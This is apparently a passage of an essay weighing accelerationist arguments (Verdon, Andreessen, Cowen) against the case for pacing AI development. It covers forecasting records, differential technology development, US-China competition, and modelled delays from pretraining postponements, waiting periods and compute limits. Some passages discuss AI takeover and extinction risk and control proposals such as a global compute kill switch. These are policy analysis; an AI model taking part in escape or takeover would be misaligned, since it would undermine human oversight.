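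In replying this way, the founders also concede that capturing energy isn't all that matters. If it were, a zombie civilisation that captured more energy would be better than a conscious one that captured less, and the founders would have no reason to reassure anyone. They evidently care about consciousness for its own sake. They're betting that competition will preserve it, so they need to know which kinds of mind will win, but by their own account nobody can predict how such a complicated system will develop.

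### How much does Andreessen rely on unpredictability?

Andreessen became the movement's most famous supporter when he published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. He lists Beff Jezos, bayeslord, Land and Hayek among its patron saints, borrows Land's idea of a techno-capital machine, and describes the market as an exploratory form of intelligence. Unpredictability appears in the manifesto mainly as an objection to central planning, where Andreessen uses Hayek's argument that planners can't gather the knowledge scattered among millions of buyers and sellers.

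His case for faster AI is mostly a forecast. He treats intelligence as the engine of progress and AI as a general problem-solver, and says that slowing AI down will cause deaths, which he calls a form of murder. Mother Jones also quotes him as calling innovation in a market system "inherently philanthropic". Someone who didn't know what AI would do couldn't make these claims. To call a slowdown murder, he has to know that AI would have saved those people and that hurrying wouldn't have killed more.

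Andreessen had been just as direct in *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*. He told the founders that society's main problem since the 1970s had been stagnation, that slow progress has an enormous opportunity cost, and that a lack of growth turns politics into a fight over fixed resources. He wondered whether this made him a full effective accelerationist, and Verdon said he'd "nailed it". But Andreessen hadn't mentioned thermodynamics, variance or the unknowable future. His argument about growth is easier to defend than theirs, though it applies much better to housing or nuclear power than to a technology that might kill everyone.

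### "We won"

The movement set out to change opinion. Verdon told Hsu's colleagues that social media pushes every debate to two extremes, so he invented a character to take the opposite extreme from AI safety. He thought policy would follow wherever opinion clustered. That strategy is a reason to be careful about treating e/acc's slogans as considered views.

Other people noticed the movement. In December 2023 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that the attitude she associated with "effective acceleration" was too dangerous for AI. Mark Pincus, the founder of the games company Zynga, invoked the movement by name after Donald Trump won the 2024 election. In April 2026 Andreessen's firm republished a debate between Verdon and Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). Buterin argued for more selective acceleration.

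"We won, right? At least for now," Verdon said in the 2026 interview, citing an administration whose AI policy he finds good and fairly libertarian. He added that the pendulum may be swinging back. It's hard to tell how much of the credit is his, because technology investors had plenty of other reasons to want less regulation, and Republicans didn't need an argument from thermodynamics to support it.

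His position has also moved. He now thinks the greatest danger is a large gap in AI power, which would let one company or country dominate the rest. He wants capable AI spread widely through open-source software. He also wants an equivalent of the Second Amendment to protect people's right to own computing hardware, an idea already in the title of Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024). He believes that many competing AIs would have no incentive to fight a very large war. His case depends heavily on this prediction about how superhuman machines would behave, which may or may not be true.

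He also argues that fear of AI is self-fulfilling. He thinks people obsessed with hostile AI are more likely to build it, just as people who study the worst viruses may leak one. He credits them with starting the current AI boom, because their vivid descriptions of superhuman AI showed the heads of AI companies how valuable a product it would be. The young Yudkowsky's career suggests he is partly right. But if what people believe and build today affects how the transition goes, then it isn't beyond human influence, and people can prepare for it as well as hasten it.

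Verdon has also softened his view of government. He used to want no centralisation, but now accepts a few simple controls from the top, like a central bank setting one interest rate. He allows that some regulation of AI might eventually make sense. "For now," he says, "I think no regulation is best until we figure out" how the technology truly works. Someone could cite the same ignorance as a reason to build nothing more powerful until we figure that out.

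## Does radical uncertainty justify "taking the plunge"?

Tyler Cowen shares Verdon's admiration for Hayek, but he argues from history instead of physics. In his March 2023 essay on Marginal Revolution, he wrote that nearly all living Americans had spent their lives "outside of history". Their country's power had kept them fairly safe, and no truly radical technology had disrupted their lives. He expected AI to end this soon and thought that most of the talk about it, hopeful or despairing, was a way of coping.

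### From the printing press to the plunge

Cowen's reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody at the start of printing or of fossil fuels had any real idea what would follow. People can predict the short-term effects of a radical technology, though imperfectly, but not the medium-term or long-term ones.
2. So every specific story about AI's future is improbable, including the stories in which it kills everyone.
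3. Destroying is easier than creating, so a disaster is easier to describe than a success. People who argue about the future for long enough therefore talk themselves into pessimism.
4. The right response is "radical agnosticism", and there is no point in arguing with the pessimists on their own terms.
5. The long calm is ending whatever people do about AI, so the real question is whether they get anything in return for the upheaval.
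6. AI could bring immense benefits, help with other existential risks and prolong American dominance. If Americans wait, they may get a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, and international agreements won't prevent it.
7. So "we should take the plunge".

Cowen's case for speed depends on steps 5 and 6, since nothing in steps 1 to 4 favours an early date over a late one. Those two steps consist almost entirely of forecasts. He predicts that the calm will end soon, that governments won't cooperate, that waiting would help China, and that AI's good effects will considerably outweigh its bad ones. Some of these could count as the short-term predictions he allows, but the last clearly doesn't. In *Thinking about Life with AI* on Daily Nous, the philosopher Justin Weinberg points out that even the claim that AI will be as disruptive and unpredictable as fire or printing is a bold prediction.

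Cowen says that anyone redoing history would take the printing press "in a heartbeat", despite the religious wars and the writings of Lenin and Hitler. He's probably right, but we can judge that only in hindsight. We also can't learn much about timing from his example, since someone can be glad of the press without minding whether it arrived in 1450 or 1460. Printing also spread slowly enough for people to respond to it. Luther's protest against the Church came about sixty years after Gutenberg printed his Bible.

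In *My thoughts on AI safety*, the economist Noah Smith (2025) makes a similar appeal to the past. He compares people who wonder what a superintelligence would do to ants five million years ago wondering what humans would do to anthills. He grants that a superintelligence might kill everyone. But he asks us to imagine hunter-gatherers who were too frightened of farming to try it, and says his instinct is to see how far technology can take us. This instinct is a view about how an intelligent species should spend its time, and he doesn't try to derive it from our ignorance of the future.

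Step 3 is the most original part of Cowen's essay. Someone can describe the end of the world in a sentence, whereas a good future takes pages to describe and usually sounds silly. But destroying may also be easier than creating in reality. A vase breaking is easier to imagine than pieces forming a vase, and it also happens more often. So the ease of imagining disasters is a reason to check disaster stories carefully, but not to assume that they're false.

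Cowen's support for alignment work is also in tension with radical agnosticism. He has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures, and he compares it to improving any other technology. The comparison is sensible, since engineers can improve a car's brakes without knowing where anyone will drive it. But his support implies he thinks preparation can achieve something. In the earlier model, that means the preparation gain is above zero, so the case for hurrying depends on how dangerous the wait is.

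### Three ways to find uncertainty reassuring

Scott Alexander named the safe uncertainty fallacy in his reply to Cowen on Astral Codex Ten. He said people had been committing it for years by assuming that AI was a long way off because they had no idea when it would arrive. Alexander himself put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 33%, so he thought things would probably turn out fine. He objected to how Cowen reached that conclusion, and he tried three readings of the argument in search of a good one.

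Perhaps Cowen means that inventions hardly ever threaten humanity, so anyone who fears one needs a strong argument. Alexander answers that the estimated risk depends on which precedents we use. People have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since they took up farming, and none has killed everyone, which suggests a risk of about 0%. But he says a more intelligent species has succeeded a less intelligent one about a dozen times in our own ancestry, and the older species has always disappeared, which suggests a risk of about 100%.

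The biology is rough, because some of those species may have gradually evolved into their successors rather than lost to them. But Alexander isn't offering 100% as his estimate. He wants to show that choosing between the two records requires arguing about whether superhuman AI would be more like a tool or a rival, which would draw Cowen into the debate he wanted to avoid.

Even the record of inventions doesn't make the risk negligible. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimated rates from short records by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. No disasters in a hundred inventions then becomes one in 102, or about 1%. (Twelve extinctions out of twelve becomes 13 in 14, or about 93%.) Suppose the transition has a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe, and the background risk over ten years is 0.3%, as calculated earlier from the Metaculus forecasts. A ten-year delay is then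 worthwhile if it removes just under a third of the danger from AI. The record is also biased towards looking safe, because nobody would have survived to count an invention that killed everyone.

Alexander's second reading, which is closer to what Cowen wrote, is that there are many possible futures, perhaps a hundred, and extinction is only one of them, so its chance is about 1%. For the starship, Alexander lists aliens who want to share technology, buy uranium, convert us to their religion or settle on Venus, and ends with "The aliens kill all humans". Someone could get the estimated danger below half a per cent by inventing more scenarios, without learning anything about the ship. The argument wrongly treats every item on the list as equally likely and equally specific.

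Another weakness of Cowen's step 2 is that it treats extinction as a specific scenario, when extinction covers every story in which everyone dies. Each story can be improbable while extinction as a whole is quite likely, just as each lottery ticket is unlikely to win although somebody usually does. The same goes for the immense benefits in step 6, which Cowen doesn't dismiss as a distant possibility.

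On the third reading, the argument is that nobody has proved AI will kill people, so we should treat the chance as zero. Alexander compares this to doctors who said early in the COVID pandemic that there was no evidence the virus could spread between people. Nobody had studied the question, so there was no evidence that it couldn't spread either. He accepts that without evidence we should usually assume a drug doesn't cure cancer, because most things don't. That assumption again rests on a base rate.

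Alexander is a little unfair to Cowen. He quotes the passages about unpredictability and then the call to take the plunge, but leaves out what Cowen wrote in between about stability, benefits and China. Cowen never said things would be fine. He anticipated the objection, asking whether you'd board a plane with "radical uncertainty" about whether it could land, and replied that we'll face the uncertainty anyway.

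The starship is a good test of that reply, because it too is coming whatever we do. Suppose we could send a signal that would make it arrive next week instead of in ten years. Few people would send it unless they had reason to think waiting ten years would leave us worse off. Cowen offers such reasons, mainly about China, but they don't follow from radical uncertainty.

### A fifty-fifty guess with two answers

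Alexander's own rule, that total uncertainty about a statement means a probability of 50%, has a problem much like the one he found in the second reading. If you know nothing about the starship's crew, the rule gives 50% to each of three statements: that they have come mainly to trade, mainly to study us, or mainly to kill us. That adds up to 150%, but at most one of the statements can be true, so the total can't be more than 100%. The rule seems harmless in his own example, whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", because nobody knows enough about bloxors to think of any alternatives.

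The obvious repair is to list the possibilities and assign each the same probability. But the advice about timing can then reverse depending on how you divide up the possibilities. Suppose a transition now has a 50% chance of going well and a delay carries a 2% background risk. The delay will either raise the chance of success by five percentage points or lower it by five, and nobody knows which. To offset the background risk, the delay needs an expected gain of about one point.

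| How someone divides the possibilities | Chance that delay helps | Expected gain | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay helps, or delay backfires | 1/2 | 0 points | Go now |
| Safety researchers catch up, or governments write better rules, or careless developers take the lead | 2/3 | about 1.7 points | Delay |

Both rows describe the same choice, and the people using them may be equally ignorant. The second person has merely thought of two ways a delay could help. Someone who thought of two ways it could backfire would get a loss of about 1.7 points, which would strengthen the case for speed.

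Alexander's complaint about Cowen still holds. He wanted Cowen to give a number and defend it, since "distant possibility" could mean anything from 1% to 33%. But anyone who chooses 50% also has to defend the way they divided up the possibilities. People who can't do that may prefer to work with a range of probabilities, as a later section explains.

### Should anyone trust a nine-part argument?

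Cowen is most convincing when he mocks the pessimists' "nine-part argument based upon eight new conceptual categories". An argument that needs all of its steps is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each of nine steps is 90% likely given the steps before it, the whole argument has a 39% chance of holding. At 80% a step, the chance falls to 13%, and at 70% to 4%. People are also bad at noticing which of their steps are weak, especially when all their friends accept those steps.

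Some of Cowen's defenders also draw on the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who argued that we learn what causes what from experience, not from reasoning alone. Nobody has experience of superhuman machines, so on this view long arguments about how they would behave deserve little weight until someone can test the steps on real systems. Historians, too, keep finding that events depended on circumstances nobody at the time could have identified.

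This seems right as advice about research. It's a good reason to prefer experiments to armchair arguments and to hold any view about the transition tentatively. But Hume's argument also applies to optimists. The inference from "technology usually works out" to superhuman AI is also untested, because experience with printing presses isn't experience with machines that make plans.

Uncertainty also makes a very low estimate of the risk hard to defend. If you think there's a one-in-ten chance that future evidence will rightly convince you the risk is at least 5%, you can't consistently put it below 0.5% today, because that possibility alone contributes a tenth of 5%.

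A disaster doesn't become unlikely just because one long argument for it fails. If there are five independent ways for the transition to go badly, each with a 10% chance, the chance that at least one of them happens is about 41%. Multiplying probabilities along a chain of steps lowers the total only when every step has to be true.

Some critics who share Cowen's enthusiasm for almost every other technology say their case doesn't need nine parts. They argue that if people create minds much faster and smarter than their own, and can copy them and set them to work on goals, those minds will end up in charge. You can predict that a chess champion will beat you without knowing how. This is a much better argument than the one Cowen mocks, but it assumes that the machines would be working against us. The critics sometimes support that assumption by saying that hardly any of the goals a mind could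 have would leave room for people. But that treats every possible goal as equally likely, which is what Alexander told people not to do with the aliens, and engineers don't pick goals at random.

Cowen's case for speed also depends on several steps. His argument about China works only if an American slowdown would let China take the lead, no agreement could prevent this, a transition led by China would go worse, and the difference would outweigh whatever the extra time could achieve. If each step is 80% likely given the ones before it, there is a 41% chance that all four hold. The argument has fewer than nine parts, but an agnostic should be uneasy about it for the same reason.

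A person who distrusts both chains could still do something useful. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called for a crash programme on alignment modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to produce COVID vaccines quickly. He wanted neither a permanent halt nor unrestricted development. Such a programme would raise the preparation gain without requiring agreement on how likely a disaster is.

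### What have AI forecasters got right?

Cowen's first premise is that nobody can predict the medium-term effects of a radical technology. People have been forecasting AI for long enough that we can check at least part of this. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, and found that AI had mostly moved faster than people expected. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were among those who underestimated it most.

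| Who made the forecast | What they forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | AI scores 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic together reach annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
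| AI researchers, median | AI solves a maths problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054 | OpenAI announced a solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026 |

These are big misses, especially the one about mathematics, but most are in the same direction, so people can learn from them. Todd says he had expected progress to slow partway back to its pre-2024 trend, and had misunderstood what steady progress looks like on a test score. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts became more accurate. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, also did well. Its makers estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described.

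Company leaders erred slightly the other way. Todd found that what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades the loudest public predictions. Of the five it had settled by August 2026, only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The failures include predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and outsmart every human by the end of 2025. People who make loud predictions probably tend to name earlier dates than most, so this doesn't really conflict with Todd's finding.

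The survey behind the 2054 figure is also often cited for how worried researchers are. According to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), it covered 1,580 researchers in 2024, and over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Researchers who misjudged AI's progress in mathematics by almost thirty years may not know much about extinction either. That is a point in favour of Cowen's agnosticism, but it's no reason to lower the 10%, because their known mistake was to expect too little from AI.

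None of this directly contradicts Cowen, since he allowed for short-term predictions and 18 months is fairly short. It also mostly concerns what AI can do, whereas he was writing about the kind of world that would follow. Someone in 1460 could have predicted cheap printed books quite accurately without foreseeing the wars of religion.

Forecasts of social effects have done better so far, but only because little has happened. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now. Predicting that the economy will carry on as usual is easy in ordinary years, so these successes can't show whether anyone would foresee a large change.

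Longer-range predictions suggest that the two kinds of question may differ. Weinberg looked at a 1950 article about life in 2000 and credited futurists of that decade with anticipating video calls, more plastics and fabrics that are easier to clean. But they assumed that a housewife would do the cleaning. A commenter replied that this was far too generous, since the article had her hosing down a waterproof living room and melting plastic dishes in hot water. Weinberg conceded that people might be equally bad at both, and a few pictures from one magazine are too little evidence to decide.

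Choosing a date for the transition requires forecasting how the chance of catastrophe would change if people delayed. AI may eventually help with such forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. It is still unclear whether they can do the same for conditional questions, which ask what would happen if something else happened. Those questions are also harder to score because, for example, if people don't delay, nobody finds out what a delay would have achieved.

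Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, says Cowen has been challenging people who worry about AI to make predictions that investors can use. Yglesias replies that they already do, and that their advice is mostly to buy. They think AI will become extremely powerful and might then kill everyone, but only the first belief affects what a person should own. Advice such as "buy Nvidia" has been very profitable. Investors can't collect on human extinction, so someone who puts the risk at 5% may hold much the same shares as someone who puts it at zero. The profits are evidence that the worriers understood where AI was heading, but they don't help anyone judge the risk of extinction.

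### Cowen's own forecasts

Since 2023 Cowen has become fairly specific about the future. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) describes a 2026 talk in which he predicted that AI would raise annual economic growth only from about 2% to about 2.5%, because "human bottlenecks" would hold it back. He expected big changes in jobs and status but no mass unemployment, and thought AI was the best hope of stabilising public debt. *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the same view and adds that he thinks the main difficulty will be adjusting to a new reality.

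These may be good forecasts, but they are medium-term ones about a radical technology. They also make hurrying look less urgent. If AI adds half a percentage point to annual growth, delaying the whole effect for ten years would leave incomes about 5% lower. That is a large loss, but far smaller than the 2023 essay's "immense benefits" might suggest. Cowen could reply that AI of this sort isn't very dangerous either. But then he would be predicting that the transition is distant or will be minor, which is different from having no idea how it would go.

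His views about rival countries have also shifted. In The Long Game's *AI With a Western Soul* (2026), a podcast recorded that February, he says the smartest AIs are "very western" in outlook and that this is arguably the biggest soft-power win in history. If they are western because America is ahead, he has a reason to want it to stay ahead, but if the cause is their training data, a Chinese lead might be less alarming than he thought in 2023.

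A month later he no longer treated American dominance as simply a benefit. In Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), he wrote that the biggest risk is that the government with the most powerful AI "becomes the bad guy itself". He had the United States in mind and gave Vietnam as an example. He now wanted "some tech accelerationism mixed with capitalism", along with prudent military procurement. He still didn't support slowing down. His column "How to Lose the AI Arms Race", which The Free Press ran the same month, has a subtitle warning that America's enemies won't slow down.

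That summer a friend asked Cowen what could stop or significantly slow AI, and he wrote in The Free Press that his answer was "Not much." The editor who introduced a reprint of Cowen (2023) had already taken this to be the essay's point. If he is right, a campaign to slow AI would fail even if the pessimists were right about everything else. But someone could believe that little can stop AI and still be certain about the outcome.

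## Is speed the only thing anyone can change?

Supporters of speed often conclude that the date of the transition is the only thing people can change, although arguing about the date may seem pointless if, as Cowen told his friend, not much can slow AI. They hold that the transition will come whatever people do and that nobody can influence what it will be like. In the earlier model, this sets the preparation gain at zero, so any background risk becomes a reason to hurry.

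On this premise, the arrival is certain and its character is fixed, but its date can be changed. These claims are hard to reconcile, because forces strong enough to defeat every attempt to stop or steer them would also have to be weak enough for someone to speed them up.

### A truck, a calm and a stream

In December 1998, Yudkowsky told Bostrom that the forces behind the Singularity were far too big for anyone to divert. He compared the Singularity to a "titanic, three-billion-ton truck heading for us", and said that nobody could stop it but people might get run over trying to slow it down. Bostrom had suggested that sooner wasn't always better and that people should take as many precautions as they had time for. Yudkowsky answered that circumstances could affect how much harm a delay did, but could never make delay beneficial.

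Being unable to stop something is not usually a reason to hasten it. Yudkowsky had a separate reason for speed, his fear of a nanotechnological war, and inevitability adds nothing to it. He also didn't consistently believe that nobody could influence the outcome. His worry that programmers might give an AI the wrong moral drives makes sense only if their choices matter, and his plan to get AI built before nanotechnology depended on changing the order in which the two arrived.

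Cowen's version is that "there is no 'ongoing stasis' option on the table". That rules out a future in which little changes, but the transition could still come in 2030 or in 2050. He also writes in Marginal Revolution that we should take the plunge, then immediately adds that we already have; if so, the advice comes too late to be useful.

The founders of Mechanize go furthest. Barnett and colleagues hold that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and roughly the same way, whatever anyone chooses now. They say bans and other barriers "will only delay the inevitable", which concedes that people can cause a delay, though the founders don't want one. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the *AI 2027* scenario, starts from a similar premise but does want delay. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that its researchers think people can't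 stave off superintelligence but can hold it back until 2040. Both groups think it is coming, so they can't be divided over whether it is inevitable.

It is also hard to argue that people can change when a technology arrives but not the order in which technologies arrive, because delaying one while the others continue changes the order. A transition in 2040 would follow several more years of alignment and computer security research than one in 2030, and several more years of weapons research too. Anyone who says people can change the date of the transition but not its character must believe that nothing in those years would affect how it went.

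Some people now argue for speed from nearly the opposite premise, that the transition is fragile. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), by the LessWrong user wolajacy, argues that AI progress depends on a self-sustaining cycle of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably mean an AI winter. On this view, people should hurry because they might otherwise never get there. That is at least a coherent reason for haste, but it can't support the inevitability argument, because it implies that a stock market scare could postpone the technology for decades.

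### Can anyone steer without a map?

In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom accepted much of the determinists' view. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential from being developed at all. But he thought people could affect how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps their order. He proposed "differential technological development", slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. In biology, for example, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors to come before new biological weapons.

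The idea doesn't require forecasting the outcome. Someone who has no idea whether there will be a terrible pandemic in the 2030s, or what would cause it, can still see that it would be better to have good vaccines first.

Vitalik Buterin, who debated Verdon, turned this into a programme for people who like technology. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) agrees with accelerationists that delaying technology is usually very harmful, but thinks AI is fundamentally different from other technologies and deserves unique care. He calls his alternative d/acc, where the *d* can mean defensive, decentralised or differential. He wants to push ahead with technologies that make protecting people easier than attacking them, such as cleaner indoor air and software that is much harder to hack. He also wants them to work without putting anyone in charge of everyone else, which addresses e/acc's distrust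 of central control better than most safety proposals do.

Defences against germs or hackers may not help much against a superintelligence, and Buterin addressed that problem more directly in a follow-up essay in January 2025. He preferred to begin with legal liability for the harm AI does. If that wasn't enough, he suggested building a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment, so d/acc now included slowing AI down as well as directing its development. Industrial AI chips would need new signatures every week from several international bodies, or they would all stop working at once.

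Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, rejects the idea that the risk is fixed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls people who imagined building AI as rolling "grim cosmic dice". He thinks the odds depend heavily on how developers train their models, how well they can look inside them, and whether they hold back models that seem wrong. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and that Anthropic's strategy makes no sense unless it's true. That's fair, particularly about Amodei's claim that the right choices can make the risks "very small". But steering is worthwhile as long as developers' choices make some difference to the odds.

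Accelerationists reply that choosing a direction requires foresight that nobody has. A 1955 essay by the mathematician John von Neumann, quoted in Nielsen's *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), supports this reply. Von Neumann thought that useful and harmful techniques lay so close together that it was never possible to "separate the lions from the lambs", and that any search for automatically safe channels of progress would end in frustration. Nielsen points out that brain-computer interfaces might help people against a hostile AI and also create new dangers of misuse.

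There are plenty of other examples. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, partly because a country with a good shield might be more tempted to strike first. Researchers worried about AI safety helped to develop training on human feedback, which became a large part of why chatbots succeeded commercially.

This is a strong objection to anyone who thinks they can sort all technologies into two piles, but a weaker argument for not trying. Suppose a funder can speed up ten projects. Each protective project takes a month off the period when a dangerous technology exists without a defence, and each one that backfires adds a month. If the funder picks correctly six times out of ten, the period shrinks by two months. The funder can often be wrong and still do some good, if the mistakes aren't much larger than the successes. To rule out steering, the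 accelerationist has to show that people can do no better than a coin toss, or that even rare mistakes would do enormous harm.

Leaving the choice to the market also sets a direction. Investors fund what they expect to sell, and it is hard to find a buyer for a defence that protects everybody. Von Neumann traced the crisis to the speed of progress, and he didn't conclude that people should go as fast as possible. He thought safety could come only from "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". Such decisions are much easier to make when there is time between them.

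### Has anyone ever held a technology back?

The best evidence for determinism is that different inventors often come up with the same thing at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the American patent office on the same day in 1876. If Bell had given up, the world would have waited very little longer for the telephone. This suggests that one person can do almost nothing to change when an invention arrives, whether by holding back or by hurrying.

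History has fewer examples of whole societies holding back, and people disagree about nearly all of them. Barnett and colleagues bring up human cloning and American nuclear power as apparent counterexamples to their view. Cloning is a weak counterexample because hardly anybody stood to make money or win a war by it. Nuclear power is a stronger one, because American companies started building almost no new reactors for over thirty years after the late 1970s, even though electricity is so valuable. France built dozens in the meantime, so a determinist can say the technology went elsewhere. Many accelerationists regard the American slowdown as a disaster that kept people burning coal. They may well be right, but they are then accepting that people can slow a technology down, which they elsewhere deny.

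Biologists found it easier to pause in 1974, when leading researchers asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments combining DNA from different organisms. Scientists largely complied until early 1975, when they agreed on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar in California. The field then grew enormously. This is an encouraging precedent for a short pause with a definite purpose, but there were few laboratories, most depended on public money, and no one expected the winner to dominate the world.

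Attempts to restrict military technology have a mixed record. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. But President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and more than sixty years later only nine do. Treaties, inspections, threats and promises of protection kept the number down, and it helped that making the bombs requires large, conspicuous factories. Training the most powerful AI currently requires large, conspicuous data centres, though a finished model can be copied onto a few hard drives.

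A Cosmos Institute reply to Mechanize offers renewable energy as a model for redirecting technology without forbidding anything. Governments subsidised solar panels for years when they made little commercial sense, and their price fell by roughly 90% during the 2010s. Getting cheap solar power a decade or two earlier changed the outcome as well as the date, even if it was bound to come eventually, as a determinist could say, because the point of having it is to burn less coal in the meantime.

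Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thinks the determinists also overlook that humanity's ability to act together can change. Kulveit grants that humanity isn't very coordinated at present, but argues that a civilisation able to act intentionally could choose which technologies to pursue. This is probably true, but it doesn't show whether the present civilisation could do so in time.

### Could America slow down if China didn't?

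Cowen thought in 2023 that no international cooperation was on offer, and most arguments that nobody can slow AI now rest on competition with China. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. They said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They described competition as a problem that governments could solve, whereas Barnett and colleagues treat it as a force that nobody can change.

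How much room the United States has to slow down depends on what its lead consists of. Amodei thinks American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Avi Parrack (2026) of the research group Forethought argues that this understates the advantage. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to computing power, so he thinks the American laboratory might work about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally good models. The United States could then give up some of its lead to work on safety and still keep pace. He adds that recklessness also causes delays, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by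 weeks to months.

Parrack also admits that the lead is an illusion if China can steal the models overnight. But in *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that if Chinese companies depend on copying American models and methods, an American slowdown slows China too, because it leaves them with less to copy. The two arguments can't both apply at full strength, because the more China relies on copying, the more an American slowdown would slow it, but the harder it would be for the US to stay ahead. Either way, the US wouldn't simply lose a month of its lead for every month of delay, although people often assume it would.

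It still couldn't last very long. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require a deal with China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute) have drafted one. A coalition led by the two countries would restrict large training runs and dangerous research while keeping today's safe applications. It would rely on verification because neither side trusts the other. Nobody has tried anything like this with AI. The nearest thing so far is a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei credits the White House with setting up. The hotline is a very small step, but it means Cowen's claim that no cooperation was available is no longer quite right.

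### Six weeks, or three days

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the alignment of its models. He still considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable".

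He called six weeks substantial in a race this close. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, delaying pretraining by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company loses little of the work that leads to better models.

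The same group has estimated the effect of stronger measures. One is a waiting period, in which a company may not use a new model for AI research until some time after training it. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is trying 14. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long this would delay superintelligence. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a limit on the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, which is 64% in their example.

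| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days, to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days, to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days, to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% limit on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | about a year, to the "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself | Larsen and Dean |

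The waiting periods delay superintelligence by more than their own length because they apply again to each new model. But research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, so the waiting periods don't provide the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped for in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The rows measure delays to different events, and they all come from one group's modelling, so they aren't independent checks on each other. Lifland stresses that his figures for waiting periods are very uncertain. Still, only a huge error could account for the difference between the first row and the last.

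One company could do more than the first row shows, since Anthropic postponed only a single run and kept its researchers at work. If it stopped altogether, its American rivals would, by Amodei's account, usually reach the same point within a few months. If every American company stopped, Chinese companies would take perhaps 6 to 12 months to get there, or longer if they depend on copying. Only an agreement that included China could bring a delay of many years. Larsen and Dean think even their one-year delay would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to arrange something more durable.

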